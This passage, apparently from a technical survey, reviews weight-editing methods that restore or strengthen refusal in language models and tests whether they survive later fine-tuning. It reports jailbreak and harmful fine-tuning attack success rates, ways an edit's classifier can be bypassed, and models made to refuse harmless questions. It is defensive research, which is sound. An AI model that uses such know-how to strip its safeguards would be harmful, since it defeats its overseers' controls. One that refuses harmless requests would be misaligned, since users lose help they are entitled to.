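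A separate detector counted repetitive answers, flagging only extreme cases, such as answers dominated by one token or ending in a loop. After strong DINM edits, unsafe answers to 50 SafeEdit attacks almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

Those edits were too strong for most of the models. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for this comparison, ten times the best rate they later found for each of the three broken models. The result shows that a setting that suits one model can ruin another, and that a classifier alone won't reveal the damage. It doesn't show that DINM always breaks Llama 3 or Mistral.

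The researchers tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps each. Stronger edits generally left fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. In Mistral 7B, high rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the output highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe answers fell slowly as repetition rose, then stopped falling while many attacks still succeeded. FT-M showed the same trade-off, even in Qwen2-7B.

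Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and chose the settings with the fewest failures for each model. The best DINM settings ranged from 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 for Mistral 7B to 13 steps at 0.0005 for Qwen2-7B. These settings didn't carry over reliably, as results on a second set of English attacks differed from those in the tuning runs.

With suitable settings, the edits can still prevent many unsafe answers. On 100 English attacks against Qwen2-7B, human judges found 88 unsafe answers before editing, 3 after DINM and 29 after FT-M. The researchers started again from the original model for each attack, so these figures measure how well an edit stops the attack it was made for.

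A repetition detector can't catch a model that refuses everything in fluent sentences. Lu and colleagues looked for that by comparing each model's answers to harmless questions before and after editing. In their results, a similarity of 100 would mean that the answers kept their meaning, and a higher fluency score means less repetition:

| Model and editor | Defense success | Average generalization | Similarity of harmless answers | Fluency |
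|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 14.8% | 33.0% | – | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, FT-L | 82.2% | 90.6% | 64.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, DINM | 82.9% | 99.4% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 44.4% | 43.5% | – | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, FT-L | 97.7% | 74.0% | 76.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, DINM | 96.0% | 86.7% | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 8.4% | 20.6% | – | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B, FT-L | 81.6% | 19.8% | 95.4 | 7.5 |
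| Mistral 7B, DINM | 81.3% | 74.0% | 66.2 | 6.7 |

DINM's near-perfect generalization on Llama 3 came from a model that had almost stopped answering questions. When asked which foods are good for a sick person, it apologized, refused and then repeated the apology. Yet its scores on the benchmark's other tests of general ability barely fell, from 64.8 to 63.0 for question answering and from 25.8 to 25.2 for summarization. DINM did much less damage to Mistral 7B, which again shows that its effects depend heavily on the model and the settings.

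Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, avoids most of this damage by editing a copy of the matrix and leaving the original in place. A small classifier reads the model's activations and sends only prompts that look harmful through the copy. On Llama 3, this kept the similarity of harmless answers at 95.4. When the researchers removed the classifier and used the edited copy for every prompt, similarity fell to 6.7, while average generalization rose from 98.6% to 99.3%. The edited weights alone therefore disrupt harmless answers about as much as DINM's do, and anyone who downloads such a model could bypass the classifier or the edited copy.

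### One safety edit on top of another

A maintainer who edits a model to block one attack will probably have to edit it again when the next one appears. The second edit can disturb the first, just as fine-tuning disturbs an edited fact. If the second edit adds $D_2$ to the same matrix, the matrix's output for an input $z$ from the first attack shifts by $D_2z$. AlphaEdit has a term that protects earlier edits, but DINM's objective protects only the model's behavior on harmless text. If two attacks produce similar inputs to the matrix, the second edit may strengthen the first or undo it, depending on which way it pushes the output.

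Dong and colleagues tested this with ten randomly chosen unsafe cases. They used DINM to edit a model for one case at a time, keeping the earlier edits, and tested it on all ten cases after each edit. If the edits don't interfere with each other, failures should fall steadily as more cases are edited.

As the edits accumulated, failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B began producing severely repetitive text. Ministral 8B stayed coherent but gave more unsafe answers, which suggests its edits were interfering with one another. Qwen2-7B had been the most robust model in the earlier tests. It improved at first, even on cases the researchers hadn't yet patched, but got worse after more than eight edits.

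This is the most direct evidence on how long DINM's edits last, and it is unfavorable for five of the six models. The test was small, with ten cases in a single random order. Dong and colleagues reply that a robust method shouldn't depend on a lucky order, which is fair, but Qwen2-7B might have begun to decline at a different point in another order. The published totals don't show which cases failed. Tracking each case separately, as the Edit Flip Ratio does for facts, would show whether an old edit was lost or a new one failed.

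The problem may be partly that the researchers tuned the settings for single edits. Mistral 7B did best with two steps for one edit, but ten edits add up to 20 steps, more than any single edit used in the tuning runs. The number of steps can't fully explain the problem, though, because Llama 2 7B went through 140 steps and kept improving.

DELMAN, proposed by Wang and colleagues, gave a more encouraging result. It follows MEMIT's approach and treats harmful words as keys. GPT-4 picks out the harmful word or phrase in each request and writes five texts containing it, and DELMAN averages the resulting inputs to the edited matrix to get a key. It then searches for a value that makes the model give a fixed one-sentence refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to neutral questions of the form "What is a bomb?". Finally, it uses MEMIT's formula to write the result into layers 7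 and 8. Editing on 200 harmful requests cut average attack success across three kinds of attack and four datasets from 23.2% to 0.1% in Llama 2 7B, and from 82.1% to 6.7% in Vicuna 7B, which had weaker safety training.

Wang and colleagues then edited Llama 2 7B four times in succession, targeting a different category of harm each time. Attack success in the categories they had already edited didn't rise after any later edit. They describe their validation of this stability as only preliminary, and they tested one model and one type of attack.

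That one model was Llama 2 7B, which was also the only one to pass Dong and colleagues' test with DINM, so the result may reflect the model as much as the method. DELMAN also directs the keys of all harmful words to the same sentence, which may have helped. Wang and colleagues found that these keys overlap considerably across categories, so a later edit would tend to push an earlier case toward the refusal the model already gives. Running DELMAN on Llama 3 or Ministral, with more than four edits, would help separate these explanations.

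### Attacks in other languages

Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks into eight languages and tested edits made in English and in each language. Most of the edits worked poorly outside English, especially in languages with less training data such as Bengali and Hindi, and some made the models less safe. Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the exception. By the automatic judge's count, its unsafe answers in Chinese fell from 86 out of 100 to 5 after edits in Chinese and to 3 after edits in English. FT-M left 82 unsafe answers after edits in Chinese but only 41 after edits in English.

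### Fine-tuning and quantization remain untested

None of these experiments fine-tuned the edited models on new data or quantized them, and no published study appears to have done either to a model edited with DINM. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* covers 254 model configurations and the factual editors MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, but not DINM.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* nevertheless repeats the original description of DINM's changes as permanent. They are permanent in the narrow sense that they stay in the weights, whereas some other methods adjust each answer as the model generates it. This doesn't mean the edit's effect survives later training.

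Pseudo-detoxified models may be the least durable. Harmless fine-tuning on well-formed text could restore a looping model's ability to write coherently, and if only the repetition had kept its answers safe, the harmful answers might return too. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in unlearning, where relearning restored a collapsed model's general ability and its forgotten knowledge together. A fair test of DINM would therefore start with an edited model that still answers harmless questions properly.

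## Restoring refusal by changing weights directly

DINM and DELMAN start from particular attacks or harmful words, while other methods compute a more general safety edit. Some of these subtract the weights of a less safe model from those of a safer one and add the difference to the model that needs repair. Others look for the refusal direction in a model's activations and write it into the weight matrices. Most of these general methods were designed to repair models that benign fine-tuning had made less safe.

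### Adding back a safety vector

RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic) repairs a fine-tuned model with one addition. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, write it as

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the repair. The safer model is the original chat model. To make the less safe one, the researchers trained a copy of the chat model to answer harmful questions. They then took the difference between the two models' weights. They didn't use a model from before safety training because such a model is usually less helpful too, so the difference would have mixed helpfulness with safety.

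The method assumes that fine-tuning changed the weights by a useful amount $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and also moved them away from safety by $-\lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$. The repair adds $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$, which leaves $-(\lambda-\gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$. If $\lambda$ were 0.8 and $\gamma$ 0.5, the model would still be 0.3 of a safety vector short. But nobody can determine $\lambda$ by inspecting a model, and the damage may not lie along this vector at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. They also tried first applying DARE, which resets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

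They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on five harmless datasets covering instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and mathematics. The repair reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over three existing safety benchmarks, from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning (with DARE) and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning (without DARE). The original model's rate was about 1.5%, so the repair after full fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost safety. It also lowered scores on the fine-tuned tasks, by about 2.4% in relative terms after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

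Results were weaker on CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote for the study. LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of questions the model answered harmfully from 2.2% to 33.6%, and the repair lowered it only to 12.2%, even though the researchers had used 100 CATQA questions to make the safety vector. On a Vietnamese translation, the repair lowered the share only from 53.6% to 27.4%.

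### Keeping only part of the vector

A safety vector may also include changes that make a model worse at other tasks. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a dataset of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Its rate of safe responses on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, is meant to keep the changes that improve safety and discard the rest.

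For each weight matrix, LSSF runs 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model and collects the matrix's outputs. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which those outputs vary most. With the strongest $r$ of them as the columns of $U$, the repair is

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,UU^{\top}\Delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is this matrix's part of the safety vector. Multiplying by $UU^{\top}$ removes whatever the vector would write outside the chosen directions. (LSSF also gives the strongest directions extra weight, which the formula leaves out.)

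LSSF uses an entropy rule to set $r$ separately for each matrix. It computes $-p_i\log p_i$ for each direction, where $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total squared singular values. It then adds these terms, strongest direction first, until they pass a chosen fraction of the full sum. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 70%, the first direction gives 31% of the sum and the first two give 71%, so LSSF would keep two.

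When the researchers added only the projected part of their jailbreak training to Llama 3.1, AdvBench safety again reached 98%, and the reasoning score stayed at 68.5. They then compared LSSF with RESTA on fine-tuned copies of the same model:

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (LoRA) | Task accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| | Safe responses, AdvBench | 4% | 51% | 100% |
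| Yahoo questions (LoRA) | Task accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
| | Safe responses, AdvBench | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers (full) | Text match (BLEU) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Safe responses, AdvBench | 11% | 91% | 99% |

RESTA's results here are much worse than in 2024, but the two studies tested it under different conditions. Zhou and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength, twice the 0.5 used in the original study, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. They also mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, so RESTA had more damage to undo. RESTA did far better on Qwen2.5 7B, where the news classifier kept 92% accuracy and gave 99% safe responses on AdvBench.

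The scores are stronger evidence for LSSF than its theory is. Zhou and colleagues' proof that the chosen directions contain the safety part of the vector assumes that changes harming general ability don't show up strongly in outputs on harmful requests. But a model reading a harmful request also has to process grammar, word order and other features of the sentence, so some of the strongest directions probably have little to do with safety.

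### Estimating the refusal direction

The other family of methods needs no second set of weights. It uses a measurement from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations of each set at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and subtract:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

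where $H$ is the harmful set and $B$ the harmless one. If the averages were $(2,5)$ and $(2,1)$, the difference would be $(0,4)$, or $(0,1)$ after scaling to length 1.

Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, but not a difference in subject matter that runs through the whole set. A candidate direction might therefore track talk of weapons and have no effect on refusal. To check for this, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, test each candidate by removing it from the model and adding it. Removing a good direction should make the model refuse less and barely change its predictions on harmless prompts. Adding it should make the model refuse even harmless requests. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the candidates and 32 to choose among them.

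### ROSI and models trained not to refuse

ROSI (rank-one safety injection) is the refusal edit $W + uv^{\top}$ that Abu Shairah and colleagues make to every matrix that writes to the running vector. With $u = \alpha\hat s$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\hat s$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $v = \bar w$, the average of the matrix's rows, the output for an input $z$ becomes

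$$W'z = Wz + \alpha\,(\bar w^{\top}z)\,\hat s.$$

The number $\bar w^{\top}z$ is the average entry of the old output $Wz$. It has no obvious connection with harm, and when it is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal. The researchers reason that the edit will move an average input toward refusal, but this doesn't follow from the algebra, so the evidence for ROSI has to come from experiments.

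The hardest of these used Dolphin models, which their makers had trained to ignore safety rules. Refusals here are on CATQA, and jailbreak success is on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in disguise:

| Dolphin model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 98.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 96.7% | 70.4% |
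| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100% | 94.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 87.5% | 63.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama refused every plainly harmful question but still answered more than 80% of disguised ones. All four models still answered at least 99.4% of 512 sampled harmless requests, and their general test scores barely changed.

Dolphin models refuse so rarely that there is little refusal to measure. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore computed the direction with a system prompt instructing the model to refuse, then removed the prompt. Without that step, three of the four models refused less after the edit than before it. The Qwen model's refusal rate, for instance, fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. ROSI therefore seems to strengthen a behavior that the model can still produce when instructed, and it may help little if the model has lost that ability.

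The edit also increased refusals in models with ordinary safety training. Yi-6B went from refusing 81.3% of harmful questions to 99.5%. Compliance with harmless requests fell most in the smallest model, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 98.6% to 91.4%. One pair of prompts was enough to raise refusals in Qwen2.5 3B from 89.8% to 99.1%. In two models, refusals stopped rising once the edit covered 30% to 40% of the layers, centered on the layer the direction came from.

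### SPECTRA: amplifying what is already there

SPECTRA (spectral refusal alignment), published in November 2026, is meant to restore refusals when a model has lost some of them through fine-tuning. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original model, where refusal is still intact, and writes it into the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues tested this choice of direction on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical text. They used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. GCG succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the fine-tuned model's own direction, and 4% after an edit to the same layer with the original model's direction.

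The method begins with a projection much like LSSF's. It runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collects the inputs $X$ that a matrix $W$ receives at each token of the responses. A singular value decomposition of $WX$ gives the $\rho$ output directions that matter most, the columns of $U$. Let

$$\Pi = UU^{\top}, \qquad \tilde W = \Pi W.$$

Of all matrices with rank at most $\rho$, $\tilde W$ reproduces $W$'s outputs on these prompts with the smallest squared error. The edit is

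$$W' = W + \alpha\,r r^{\top}\tilde W.$$

Chhabra and colleagues prove that this amounts to a push along $r$ whose strength depends on the input. If $h = Wx$ is the old output for an input $x$, then

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,r r^{\top}\Pi Wx = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\,r^{\top}\Pi h.$$

They argue that $\beta$ will be large for harmful prompts, whose outputs should lie mostly in the directions that $\Pi$ keeps, and close to zero for harmless ones. The proof doesn't cover this last step, which depends on where a real model's activations lie.

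A two-dimensional case shows how it can go either way (the numbers are invented). Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that outputs equal inputs, and let $r = (0,1)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose the harmful prompts produce the outputs $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$. Both lie along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so with $\rho = 1$

$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.24&1.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

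The harmful output $(3,4)$ becomes $(3,6)$, a strong push toward refusal. A harmless output of $(4,-3)$ doesn't change, because it is perpendicular to the harmful direction $(0.6,0.8)$. But a harmless output of $(5,0)$, which had no refusal component, becomes $(5,1.2)$ because it partly overlaps with the harmful direction. An output of $(-3,-4)$ would move away from refusal, to $(-3,-6)$.

Without the projection, the edit would be $W + \alpha\,rr^{\top}W$, which multiplies the part of every output that lies along $r$ by $1+\alpha$. This would push each output further in whichever direction it already leans, toward refusal or away from it. The projection limits what gets amplified, but less than the term "low-rank" suggests, because Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions for the medical and finance versions of Llama 2 and 3,096 for the legal version.

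They measured the selectivity on one model, the medical Llama 2, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They took the measurement at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The push along the original model's direction was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The push along the fine-tuned model's own direction was only slightly stronger for harmful prompts, which helps explain why that direction worked less well.

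The same measurements showed that, on harmful prompts, the edited layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than before fine-tuning. This was mainly because earlier layers were sending it weaker inputs, and almost none of the loss came from changes to the layer's own weights. In the terms used above for edited facts, the loss came through the altered input $\delta$ and hardly at all through $D$. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker signal later in the network but doesn't undo the change that weakened it.

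### SPECTRA's results on five models

Chhabra and colleagues tested five publicly available fine-tuned models. Besides GCG, they used adversarial decoding, which manipulates how the model picks its words, and two attacks, GPTFuzz and TAP, in which software automatically rewrites the prompt. They ran GCG against the edited weights themselves, a harder test than reusing strings found on the old model. The last column gives attack success on harmful questions from the model's own field. Each cell shows the rate before and after the edit:

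| Model | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.0% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
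| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The Gemma models improved a great deal, but the finance version of Llama 2 mostly didn't. Of the attacks on it, only TAP's success rate fell sharply, to zero. Adversarial decoding and GPTFuzz succeeded exactly as often as before, and GCG still worked nearly half the time. On financial questions, the model improved by only two prompts out of 142. It already refused all ordinary harmful requests, so it had no room to improve there. The paper describes the improvement as substantial across all the models, which doesn't fit the results for this one.

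To check for needless refusals, the researchers gave each model 1,000 harmless instructions before and after the edit. The rate of false refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points in the finance version of Gemma 2 and changed by less than 1 point in the other four models. When they applied ROSI to the same models, the rate rose by 7.5 points on average. But they don't report attack success rates for the rival methods, so readers can't tell whether the methods were compared at equal strength. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, and the prompts in XSTest would have been a harder test.

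It also isn't clear how much the projection contributes. On the medical Llama 2, editing the full matrices cut the success rate of GCG to 4% and of adversarial decoding to 10.8%, about the same as SPECTRA's 6% and 9.6%. The projection is meant to protect harmless behavior, but the paper reports no false refusal rate for the full-matrix version. General test scores mostly moved by 3.5 points or less in either direction. The largest drop was 5 points, on yes-or-no questions, in the finance version of Gemma 2.

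### Steer2Edit and training on a small dataset

Steer2Edit spreads the edit unevenly over a model's parts. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, treat each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and each MLP neuron as a separate component with its own matrix $W_i$. With $\hat v$ for the refusal direction of the block, scaled to length 1, each component gets

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top}\hat v}{\|W_i^{\top}\hat v\|}.$$

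Substituting $\hat k_i$ turns this into a multiple of $\hat v\hat v^{\top}W_i$, which is SPECTRA's amplifier without the projection. Unlike in SPECTRA, each component has its own strength $\lambda_i$, which can be negative.

The strength depends on $g_i$, the cosine of the angle between $\hat v$ and the component's output for an average input:

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-\rho a,\,0)}{\rho(1-a)}.$$

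Here $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing (it is unrelated to SPECTRA's rank), and $a$ controls how many components stay unedited. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, a head with $g_i = 0.20$ gets an edit strength of 1, one with $g_i = 0.10$ gets no edit, and one with $g_i = -0.18$ gets $-0.5$, which reduces how much it steers the model away from refusal. The best settings for safety mainly changed a few attention heads in the later layers.

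On Llama 2 7B, Steer2Edit raised average refusals under two strong attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. False refusals of borderline but safe prompts also rose, from 60.1% to 66.4%. On the 70B version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, while accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to the task, but it barely changed refusals on the 7B model, leaving them at 50.3%. AlphaEdit modified only one layer, which may explain the result as much as its null-space constraint does.

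The researchers also compared their edit with training. They took the refusals that they had used to compute the direction and fine-tuned the models on them, once by changing all the weights and once with rank-one LoRA. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models often refused harmless questions as well and lost accuracy, Mistral 7B most of all. Rank-one LoRA did almost nothing. (The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of figures.)

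This fine-tuning is a weak stand-in for ordinary safety training because the models saw only refusals and had no examples to teach them when to answer. Steer2Edit's direction, by contrast, came from both refusals and helpful answers. Limited capacity, which Sun and colleagues blame for rank-one LoRA's failure, can't be the whole explanation. Steer2Edit moves all the heads in an attention block along the same $\hat v$, so their combined edit to $W_O$ also has rank one, as does the combined edit to the neurons that share $W_{\text{out}}$. LoRA could therefore have represented the same change, but the training didn't find it, perhaps because of the data or the settings.

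### Repairing a model and making the repair last

Nearly all of these experiments stop once the model is repaired. The main experiments on RESTA and the full evaluations of LSSF, SPECTRA and Steer2Edit do not test the repaired model after further fine-tuning or quantization. Zhou and colleagues call LSSF robust because it worked when they varied the amount of harmful data in the fine-tuning set, but the model saw that data before the repair. This shows that LSSF can repair heavy damage, but not whether the repair lasts.

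SPECTRA's measurements give some reason for concern. If one round of fine-tuning weakened the inputs to the layer that writes refusal, another round could weaken them again, and $\beta$ would shrink with them.

Only ROSI's developers tested an edit against later training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for 3,000 steps on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, and applied ROSI either before or after. Some runs used SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the LoRA weights to preserve safety:

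| Order of changes | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no edit | 99.8% |
| LoRA only | 82.7% |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% |
| SafeLoRA only | 95.5% |
| SafeLoRA, then ROSI | 98.9% |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100% |

ROSI recovered less than 3 of the 17 points lost to fine-tuning when applied afterward, but it prevented most of the loss when applied beforehand. After the same training, the model edited in advance scored 15.9 points higher than an unedited one. The usual before-and-after measure of durability would not show this benefit, because the original model already refused nearly everything and ROSI could add only 0.2 points. *LoX* (2025) also strengthens safety before fine-tuning.

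Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that a rank-one edit struggles to restore refusal once fine-tuning has disrupted it, yet ROSI restored a great deal of refusal in their own Dolphin experiments. The direction used for the edit may explain the difference. They first used a system prompt to elicit refusals from the Dolphin models, and Chhabra and colleagues found that a direction taken from the fine-tuned model itself works poorly for repairing refusal.

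The test in ROSI's favor is also undemanding. It covers only one model and one harmless dataset. After fine-tuning, it measures only refusals of direct questions, without trying jailbreaks or checking responses to harmless requests. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which left ROSI's change in the weight matrices and could only work around it, whereas full fine-tuning could overwrite it.

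## What later training does to installed refusal

ROSI protected refusal better when applied before fine-tuning than after. LoX (low-rank extrapolation) is also applied after safety training and before release. Its developers tested it against five kinds of later training, two of them harmful.

### Strengthening safety training before release

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start by giving a base model ordinary safety training. For each matrix, they subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the safety update $\Delta$. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which this update is strongest. With the top $k$ directions as the columns of $U_k$, the matrix they would release is

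$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta.$$

With their usual $\alpha$ of 1.25, the update becomes 2.25 times as large along the chosen directions and stays the same elsewhere. The projection has the same form as LSSF's, but its directions come from the weight update.

To choose $k$, the researchers rebuild the model with only the strongest $r$ directions of the update. They look for the smallest $r$ that keeps attack success within 1 percentage point of the fully trained model's. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 given safety training on 65,600 examples, six directions out of 4,096 were enough. Three were enough for their other models.

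They then fine-tuned this Llama 2 with and without LoX and sent it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Attack success had been zero before fine-tuning:

| Later training | Attack success without LoX | Attack success with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Harmless instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
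| 10 examples meant to make the model obey everything | 84.3% | 42.3% |

LoX barely affected what the model learned. Accuracy on mathematics was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without.

More safety training also helped. After the mathematics training, a Llama 2 trained on only 22,500 safety examples had an attack success rate of 47%. LoX cut this to 13%, close to the 11% of the model with nearly three times as many examples and no LoX. After Alpaca, LoX cut the rate only from 69% to 56%, still far above the 32% of the model with more examples.

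### Limits of the LoX tests

The results vary widely between runs. Three repeats of the obedience attack on the main model succeeded 12%, 38% and 77% of the time with LoX, and 78%, 85% and 90% without it. On the Llama 2 with less safety training, LoX raised the attack's average success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. A weaker edit to the main model, with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and six directions, also raised attack success, to 97.6%. In two versions of Mistral 7B, LoX blocked most obedience attacks but lowered attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only 3 points, to 77% and 66%.

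Perin and colleagues also trained for longer and at higher learning rates on two of the harmless datasets. In the most helpful models from the Dolly runs, attack success was 60% without LoX and 33% with it, so much of the protection was gone. At the highest learning rate on mathematics, LoX gave no benefit. They didn't vary training length or learning rate in this way for the harmful attacks, but *TamperBench* (2026) includes searches over training settings for both harmful and harmless data.

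Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the main model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5 and reduced some of its refusals to the single word "No". Stronger settings produced nonsense. The judge, another language model, counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the worst of five safety scores, so it treated somewhat harmful answers as safe.

### Erosion or dilution

Perin and colleagues think fine-tuning damages safety by working against the strongest directions of the safety update. As evidence, they measure how much of the total weight change since the base model lies along those directions:

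$$R = \frac{\|U_kU_k^{\top}(W-W_{\text{base}})\|}{\|W-W_{\text{base}}\|}.$$

With ten directions, $R$ fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the main model after the mathematics training. In the model with the least safety training, which became much less safe, $R$ fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

But $R$ can fall even if the safety update is intact. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that safety training changed a matrix by 6 along the chosen directions and by 8 perpendicular to them. The total change is $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$, so $R$ is 0.6. If fine-tuning then raises the 8 to 17, the total becomes about 18 and $R$ falls to 0.33, although the 6 hasn't changed. To distinguish erosion from dilution, one has to measure the edit itself.

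### Behavior can return while the edit stays

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports such measurements for two edits in each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened refusal, and the other shortened answers by amplifying a brevity direction, much as SPECTRA amplifies refusal, but without SPECTRA's projection.

The researchers then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised training used 262,144 instruction examples, of which they estimate that 0.1%, or about 260, were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows each edit's durability. A figure above 100% means that training strengthened the effect, and a negative one means that the behavior went back past its starting point:

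| Model | Weakened refusal, supervised | Weakened refusal, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

Supervised training thus restored most of the lost refusal. The edited SOLAR ended at 62% refusals, while the same training raised an unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%. Compared with the trained unedited model, about 30% of the edit's effect remained, though compared with the original 60% the effect seems to be gone.

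Both edits lasted well under reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens edits less than other training. The reinforcement learning here used different data and a learning rate ten times lower. It also rewards only answers the model itself produces, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

The edits themselves hardly changed in any of the 20 runs. With $E$ for the edit and $U$ for the later change to the same matrix, the researchers calculated the share of the edit that training had reversed:

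$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}.$$

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The reversal averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

An invented refusal edit shows how its effect can disappear anyway. Let the second output measure refusal, and let

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

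For a harmful prompt with input $(1,2)$, the edit adds 4 to refusal and later training subtracts 3.2, removing 80% of the effect. Yet the reversal is only $0.2/4$, or 5%, because nearly all of the reduction came through the first input, whose weight the edit didn't change.

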